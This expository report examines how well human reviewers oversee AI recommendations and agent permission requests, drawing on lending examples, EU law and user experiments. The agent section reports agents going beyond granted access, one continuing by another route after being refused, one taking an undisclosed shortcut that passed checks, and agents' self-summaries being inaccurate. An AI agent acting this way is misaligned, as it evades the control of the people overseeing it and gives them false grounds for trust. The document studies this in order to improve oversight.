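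If the officer sees only the word "refuse", they can't tell the two kinds of disagreement apart. The chance that refusal is right is then 40% × 1 + 60% × 0.45, or 67%, so a rational officer approves all 100 refusals and is right in 67. Hiding the reasons raises approvals from 40 to 100 and lowers the number of correct decisions by six. It also makes an approval weaker evidence that the refusal is right, since every approval was right when the officer could see the reasons. The effect is larger for officers who know they often overlook things, because they are more likely to assume the AI has spotted something they missed.

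Extra information can't reduce accuracy on average for a rational officer who cares only about being right. In Li and colleagues' model, opacity can improve decisions because experts also care about their reputation. Skilled experts trust their own judgement, so less skilled ones reject good advice to look skilled. If the AI hides its reasons, skilled experts defer to it more often, and the others can then follow it without looking unskilled. Opacity can also lead experts to investigate further, because they can't settle a disagreement by reading the AI's reasons.

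The model predicts that visible reasons will reduce approval whenever they reveal only a difference of judgement. The experiments mostly suggest the opposite. In the MIT Solve screening, GPT-4's written rationales increased agreement on matters of opinion. A likely cause is that real reviewers are persuaded by arguments that the model's expert would see only as rival opinions. The model also assumes that the reasons are accurate. If the explanation cites a debt but the system actually relied on a postcode, the officer will put the disagreement in the wrong category.

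### What the law asks of reviewers

The European Union's AI Act has rules on both oversight and over-reliance, but the main ones don't apply yet. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online text of the provision as of 27 July 2026, says that developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Under Article 26(2), an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

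*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and postponed both articles. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as lending and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. A high-risk system in service before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank could therefore keep using an old lending model outside these rules for years.

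The same regulation softened a duty that already applies. Organisations now only have to take measures to help their staff learn about AI, rather than ensure that they know enough.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the Act for making the developer responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, although much of the bias comes from how the organisation using the system sets up the work. They also think the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. A developer could presumably comply by adding a paragraph to the manual, and an officer who understands automation bias can still approve a mistaken refusal.

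For remote biometric identification, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 1.4 and the two are independent, together they raise a 50% chance that the match is correct to 66%. If both people respond to the same persuasive text, the second confirmation adds less, or in the extreme case nothing.

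Article 86 gives affected people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that are based on the output of most Annex III systems, even if a human made the final choice. The postponement did not include this article, and the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) confirms that the Act's general starting date remained 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then. The explanation is for the applicant, and the article doesn't specify what the officer should see before signing.

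Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already restricts decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that rest solely on automated processing. A bank can't avoid this restriction by having an employee approve the decisions as a formality. Under guidelines from the EU's data-protection authorities, human oversight must be meaningful and carried out by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Under the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone who applies this test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling.

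None of these laws expressly requires an organisation to test how often its reviewers catch errors. One could argue that oversight can't be effective under Article 14, or meaningful under data-protection law, unless someone has checked, but the texts leave the method to the organisation. The closest thing to such a requirement Yorke found in 37 UK and EU documents is a non-binding UK framework for testing AI in the public sector, which recommends testing whether non-technical users can spot invented facts, bias and off-topic outputs.

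An explanation could even help a bank pass the legal test while making its sign-offs less informative. An officer who has spent two minutes on the system's reasons looks more involved than one who has read a single word, but finding out whether that officer is more likely to stop a wrong refusal requires data on known errors.

### Agents that ask permission

An AI agent carries out a task by taking actions, such as sending emails or deleting files. Many agents ask a person for permission before doing something consequential, and the person signs off by clicking "allow".

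In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested how well people supervise an AI agent. In August 2026, 113 people without a software background oversaw an assistant as it handled email, a trip to the airport and related chores over a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 11 that the day's tasks required and seven that went beyond them.

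One group decided on every action. For a second group, a language model had already screened the actions. It allowed eight necessary ones and referred the other ten to the participant. The third group first set each of four categories of action, such as spending money, to "allow", "ask" or "never", and then decided only on actions in the "ask" categories. The table shows how often people approved the seven extra actions when asked.

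| Action beyond the task | Decided on everything | Model screened first | Set own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
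| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who set their own rules approved the most, the opposite of what one would hope. This may be partly because those most opposed to an action had chosen "never" and so received no request. But even if we count every automatic block as a refusal, 60% of the extra actions in this group went ahead. The participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they had mostly put off the decision. People in all three groups reported feeling in control.

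Not all of these approvals are mistakes, since someone might want the insurance or the call to the airport. Nothing real was at stake. Yan showed everyone the same request wording, with no recommendation, so the results show how much people approve before an agent argues for approval.

The first two groups are a real example of the selection problem. Those who decided on everything approved 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the extra ones, a likelihood ratio of 2.3, and about 79% of the actions they approved were necessary. Going by Yan's averages, people in the screened group approved about 89% of the necessary actions referred to them and 46% of the extra ones, a ratio of 1.9. They were only slightly worse at telling the two kinds of action apart, but just 45% of the actions they approved were necessary, because the model had already removed most of the necessary ones.

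For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 about what guides them when a coding agent requests permission. Of the 115, 107 answered the questions on permissions. Nearly everyone (98%) was more willing to allow an action that only read files, and 81% were more willing if the agent's access was clearly limited. Two-thirds were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task. More than half (57%) were more willing if they trusted the tool or its vendor from experience or reputation, and a system description can create that kind of impression.

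Fewer than half of respondents (48%) said they read requests carefully, while 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. Many check the agent's reasoning, but 42% sometimes skip that check or cut it short because of time, fatigue or too much text. One interviewee with three hours to deliver a piece of work didn't plan to read anything. These are self-reports, so the true rates of carelessness are probably higher.

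Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93% approval rate for permission requests among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That rate alone doesn't show how strongly an approval indicates that a request is sound. If 90% of the requests are sound, users might be approving every sound one and stopping 70% of the rest, which would make approval 3.3 times as likely for a sound request as for an unsound one, or they might be approving 93% of both kinds, for a likelihood ratio of 1.

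A permission also covers less than it seems to. One practitioner gave an agent access to a whole workspace in order to change one project, and it changed others too. Another approved an action, and the agent did something different from what they expected. This second practitioner also described refusing several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued another way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the alternative was legitimate. Someone who permits an agent's action may be approving only a description of it, unlike a loan officer who confirms a refusal and knows what will happen next.

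Checking what an agent did can take longer than the task seems to justify. Passi and Singh describe a team of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to work out which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart. The log was 7,230 words long and would take about half an hour to read. In Yan's experiment, people who decided on every action spent about eight seconds on each. An agent's own summary would be quicker to read, but Passi and Singh consider such accounts a poor substitute for a reliable record because they are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

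They also saw a case in which the result alone did not reveal a flawed method. In a biology laboratory, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies. Instead, it used one fly to represent the group, and that fly happened to be close to the average. The result was within the permitted margin of error, so the researchers at first thought the agent had succeeded. They found the shortcut only when they checked its steps.

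## Explanations and procedures that help reviewers tell good decisions from bad

Researchers caught the fruit-fly agent's shortcut by going through the agent's steps. Few reviewers have time for that, so an explanation could help them most by making the check quicker.

### Checking an answer, and what the check costs

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people check the AI's answer. Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation made this possible, then looked at whether people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. They did in all five cases where people could check the answer, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, a recommendation and a confidence score were enough to produce the same advantage.

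This pattern is less conclusive than it looks, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results had come out. The standard for success is also demanding, since reviewers given an explanation must be more accurate than either they or the AI would be alone. An explanation that raises reviewers' accuracy from 60% to 75% would still fail if the AI alone gets 80%.

In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI gives Einstein's birthplace as Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that confirms it, so the reader needs nothing else. In another, an AI calls a film review positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. But the review ends by calling the film terrible, and the reader can only find that out by reading the whole review, which is the work the AI should have saved them. For a single decision, Fok and Weld think that faithfulness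 matters less than whether the reader can check the answer. A justification that the AI made up afterwards can still help if the reader can use it to confirm that the answer is right.

The maze experiments in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* show that, to reduce over-reliance, an explanation must also make checking the AI's answer much easier than doing the task. In the first experiment, 340 people worked with an AI that chose the right exit 80% of the time. A highlighted path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes (50 squares on a side) but had no clear effect in mazes of 10 or 25 squares. A written description of the path didn't reduce it at any size, presumably because people found it tedious to trace. In a small follow-up, the highlighted path turned blue where it went through a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted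 a wrong answer. People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

The estimates for the medium and large mazes overlap a good deal, so the first experiment doesn't establish that difficulty caused the difference in results. The maze solutions were also unusually easy to check, because every wrong path crossed a wall. The reasons given for a bad loan decision rarely contain such an obvious mistake.

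Suppose the AI recommends refusal because repayments would exceed 40% of an applicant's income. Adding up a year of payslips with irregular overtime might take the officer 15 minutes. If the explanation lists the 12 amounts and where to find them, the officer can compare them with the payslips in a minute or two and will notice a misread figure. Both accounts predict that this explanation helps. The effort account also implies that it would help much less if the applicant had a single fixed salary, since the officer could do that sum unaided in seconds.

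Now suppose the AI recommends refusal because the applicant will probably default, and cites a short employment history and a large card balance. The officer can confirm both facts just as quickly, but they don't establish the prediction. To judge that, the officer has to assess the application from scratch. Neither account predicts that this explanation will improve the decision, even though it may all be true.

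A case can therefore be close to the line and still be easy to check. An applicant at 39.6% is very close to the limit, but if the rulebook specifies the averaging period, the officer can settle it with arithmetic. When competent reviewers disagree about the standard itself, no explanation can make the answer checkable. The screening experiment at MIT Solve is consistent with this distinction, since GPT-4's rationales swayed people on matters of opinion but had no clear effect on factual criteria.

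### Saying where the system fails

Reviewers can't check every output with equal care, so it should help them to know where the system tends to go wrong. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this with 225 people on three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 had an AI, and 25 had the same AI with notes on the kinds of item it handled badly.

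Everyone judged 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary ones, but on only two of five from one difficult group and one of five from another. With birds, for example, it confused two woodpecker species 80% of the time, and the note gave that figure whenever either species appeared.

People who had the AI and the notes were more accurate than people without AI on the hotel reviews (by 6 to 22 percentage points, the 95% interval) and on the birds (by 0 to 16). They were no better on the satellite images, where people alone already got about 90% right. But these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the notes. Among people who had the AI, overall accuracy did not differ significantly with and without the notes in any task. The notes clearly helped with the woodpeckers, where people with only the AI did worse than people working alone, and the notes removed that loss.

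The hotel reviews show how hard such a note can be to use. The AI was right about only one in five reviews with more than three exclamation marks. Since reviews were either genuine or fake, participants with notes could have got four in five of these right by always choosing the opposite of the AI's answer, but they did no better than people without notes. Their gain over people without AI came mainly from ordinary reviews, where they relied on the AI more. That was sensible because the AI was 95% accurate on ordinary reviews, but it isn't what one expects from a warning about failures. The notes had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the AI.

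A bank could write a similar note, such as "right in 60% of cases within one percentage point of the limit", so that officers don't apply an overall accuracy figure to a borderline case. The hotel reviews suggest the note should also include what to do next, for example which payslips to add up.

### Better explanations of single posts and videos

Content moderators have to notice prejudice that a post only implies. In *BiasX* (2023), 454 online workers judged 30 posts, of which ten were easy, ten were subtly toxic, and ten looked toxic but weren't. Some workers saw no explanation. Others saw a sentence naming the targeted group and the implied stereotype, or noting that the post used profanity without prejudice.

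When experts wrote these sentences, accuracy rose by 7.2 percentage points on the ten subtly toxic posts and by 7.7 on the harmless ones that looked toxic. Sentences from GPT-3.5 raised it by only 2.4 points on the subtly toxic posts, and were correct for only six of them. The model wrongly explained one post as harmless, and 39.8% of workers who saw that explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who saw no explanation. Both kinds of explanation added four to five seconds per post.

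This is some of the best evidence that explanations help with hard cases. However, the experts' sentences were always correct and nearly stated the answer, so workers could improve just by believing them. The experiment doesn't show whether workers would have rejected a well-written sentence that was wrong. The researchers also kept only hard posts that they could label unambiguously, which leaves out posts on which competent moderators would disagree.

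In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) tested both correct and wrong explanations on 25 professional moderators at Snapchat. Each moderator judged 800 posts with no explanation, 800 with the general policy rule the post supposedly broke, and 800 with the relevant words marked, for instance as the target of an attack or as a dehumanising comparison. In each set, 10% of the posts broke no rule and another 10% broke one but came with a wrong explanation.

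The marked words saved the moderators 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of their time, while the general rule saved nothing. Neither changed accuracy, even on the harmless posts or the ones with wrong explanations. However, the researchers measured accuracy against labels from crowdworkers, who may have been wrong more often than the professional moderators. In a survey afterwards, 20 of the 25 moderators said they looked at the general rule only when in doubt. If that is accurate, even text that reviewers mostly ignore could influence borderline decisions.

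An inaccurate explanation can also lead a reviewer to reject good outputs. In the video-review experiment in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*, people given poor explanations were less willing to accept correct answers and performed worse on the task than people given accurate explanations or none. The paper attributes this to explanations that misrepresent how the system works. This may be compatible with Fok and Weld's view that faithfulness is a minor matter, though the two seem to conflict. An explanation that points to the wrong part of a video is unfaithful, but it also sends the reviewer to the wrong place to check.

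### Judging first, waiting and asking

Other researchers have left the explanation alone and changed what people do before they read it. They call such procedures cognitive forcing, because they are meant to interrupt quick acceptance and make people think. (Showing arguments for and against an answer has a similar aim.)

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in photographs of meals and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In the ordinary version, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing versions, participants had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

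| Choice of ingredient | No AI | Explanation at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing made people much better at resisting wrong suggestions, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, so they must also have rejected more of the right ones. The table implies that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time if its explanation appeared at once and about 67% of the time with forcing. This is still an improvement in signal-detection terms, because sensitivity rises from roughly 0.2 to 0.5, although people also become less willing to accept suggestions. But with a system that is right 95% of the time, the same changes would lower accuracy by almost four percentage points, because there would be many more right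 suggestions to reject.

The three forcing versions did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer judging first to a 30-second wait. In their student-records experiment, Spillner and colleagues even found more over-reliance among people who had committed to an answer first.

Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by how much they enjoy effortful thinking. They conclude that forcing mostly benefited those who enjoy it, which worried them because these people already did better at the task. Their conclusion holds for choosing both the ingredient and its replacement. For choosing the ingredient alone, both halves improved by similar amounts when the AI was wrong, from 8% to 29% correct among those who enjoy such thinking and from 9% to 26% among the others.

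Results since then have been mixed. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing procedures failed to reduce the influence of biased recommendations when 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two experiments, with 264 and 210 people, in which the tasks were finding the shortest route through a network and correcting spelling and grammar. For some participants, the AI explained only part of its solution, so they had to work out the rest. They accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw no explanation but more than people who saw the full one, plausibly because hiding part of the solution makes answers to tasks like these harder to check.

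*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the forcing procedures that reduce over-reliance most are often the ones people find frustrating or cumbersome. Participants in the meal experiment rated the forcing versions as more complex. De Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that researchers have mostly tested these procedures in single sessions. In daily use, a loan officer who faces a 30-second wait forty times a day may well spend it on something other than reviewing the application.

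### Warnings about error

A warning takes far less of a reviewer's time. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked people to classify invented tissue samples by whether they had more dark or more light cells. The closest samples were split 60 to 40, so this is one of the few experiments with cases at measured distances from a fixed line. In the first experiment, the AI was wrong about every sample with 40% dark cells and right about all the others.

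Among 175 students, those who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy misclassified 29% of the samples on which it was wrong, compared with 20% for those who had read that it was right 80% of the time and 13% for those who had read that it was wrong 20% of the time. When the AI was right on samples equally close to the line, the error rates were 5%, 6% and 7%, in the same order, so the warning led students to reject little or no additional good advice. On samples further from the line, hardly anyone made mistakes with or without a warning.

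The significant difference was between students who read "20% wrong" and those who read nothing, and it appeared only in the second half of their work with the AI. "20% wrong" and "80% right" did not differ significantly. Vicente and Matute add that Kim and Song found no difference between the two wordings either, so the evidence that the first works better is weaker than it seemed in the earlier discussion of system descriptions.

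In a second experiment, with 198 people, a general reminder that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes also reduced errors on the samples the AI got wrong, from about 30% to 17%. But in the third experiment, people who had the AI and the warning still made more errors than people who worked alone, so the warning removed only part of the AI's influence. The task was easy enough that most of them didn't need help, which limits how far the result applies to harder work.

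### The same facts in a different order

Reviewers of an AI agent's actions may see all the facts and still miss how they are connected. Suppose a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and, several steps later, asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks harmless, so the request seems fine unless the reviewer remembers what the agent put in the file.

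Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers make 12 such decisions each. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. One group of 20 saw an ordinary prompt with a short description, and a second group of 20 saw the exact details of the action. The third group also saw the user's instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth group saw the same facts as the third, with a statement that gave no verdict but described what the action would do in light of the earlier steps, for example, that the file contained raw rows and would go to the auditor.

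The approvals in the table are out of 120 for each kind of request. The last two columns follow from them.

| Interface | Legitimate requests approved | Unsafe requests approved | Sensitivity (*d*′) | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 110 | 66 | 1.26 | −0.75 |
| Exact details | 108 | 52 | 1.45 | −0.56 |
| Log in order of time | 105 | 39 | 1.60 | −0.35 |
| Same facts, by consequence | 103 | 29 | 1.77 | −0.19 |

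With each step, people got better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones and also became stricter. Their approval became stronger evidence that a request was safe. With the short description, they were 1.7 times as likely to approve a safe request as an unsafe one, and with the consequence display they were 3.6 times as likely.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. When the two interfaces showed identical facts, people made ten fewer unsafe approvals with the consequence display. The adjusted drop was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a drop of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so it includes no effect. Decisions were about five seconds faster with the consequence display, so it seems at least to save some of the work of piecing the log together. It didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of steps, where people approved 7 of 30 with either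 interface.

The display also depends on software that works out the consequences. The researchers built it from a record of what the agent did, not from the agent's own account. In a separate test, the software detected 89% of violations. A reviewer who gets used to reading the consequence statement might miss the other 11% more easily than someone who reads the log. The experiment with people did not test this, because it assumed that every statement was correct.

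### Testing an explanation in an organisation's own review

A bank can run much the same experiment on its own officers, though no law expressly requires it. The bank takes past applications, each with a fixed recommendation, and randomly assigns officers to one of two versions of the screen that differ only in the explanation. It should mix the test files in with ordinary work if it can, because people read more carefully when they know they are being tested. None of the test decisions should reach an applicant.

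The hardest part is finding recommendations that the bank knows to be wrong. Loans that ended in default are a poor source. Fok and Weld describe two borrowers with identical applications, one of whom repays while the other doesn't. The same recommendation would be right for one and wrong for the other, and no reviewer could tell which. Files where the bank's rules determine the answer, or mistakes found on appeal, are better sources. The system's real errors are more useful than invented ones because they come with the explanations that officers will have to see through.

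The test should also include borderline applications without a settled answer, but the bank has to analyse them separately. For these, it can measure whether the explanation changes how many recommendations officers approve, but not whether they approve the right ones. To find such applications, the bank could ask other officers to judge files without any AI and keep those they disagree on. These officers should be people who haven't worked with the system, because Vicente and Matute's participants tended to repeat the AI's mistakes even when they later worked without it.

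The bank then compares how often officers approve right and wrong recommendations. Suppose that without the explanation they approve 80% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones, and that with it they approve 62% of the wrong ones. If the explanation has only made them more lenient, they should now approve about 87% of the right ones. A higher figure would mean that their sensitivity has improved, and a lower one that it has worsened. The bank would see harm in all three cases if it checked only the wrong recommendations, and might see none if it checked only total approvals.

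The bank needs about 265 independent decisions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 62% at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a difference of 12 percentage points between the explanation's effects on right and wrong recommendations, it needs roughly 530 decisions on each kind of recommendation in each group, or about 2,100 altogether.

Decisions by the same officer aren't independent, because some officers approve more than others. If each officer judges *m* cases and two decisions by the same officer have a correlation of ρ, the bank should multiply the number of decisions by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With 20 cases per officer and a correlation of 0.05, 265 decisions per group becomes about 517, which requires 26 officers per group. Hossain and colleagues allowed for this in their analysis, and for different people judging the same scenarios. Their interval is wide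 mainly because only 240 of the 960 decisions were about unsafe requests in the two groups with identical facts.

A small bank can learn more from each officer by showing every officer some files with explanations and some without, chosen at random, and comparing that officer's decisions on the two sets. This works for explanations of individual decisions but not for a description of the system, because officers can't forget the description once they have read it. To test a description, the bank has to show it to some officers and not to others.

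If the system is wrong 5% of the time and the test uses the same error rate, the bank needs 5,300 reviews per group to collect 265 decisions on wrong recommendations. Most organisations will therefore have to include more errors in the test than their officers normally see. Officers who notice this have good reason to become stricter, so the test may understate how many wrong recommendations they approve in their ordinary work.
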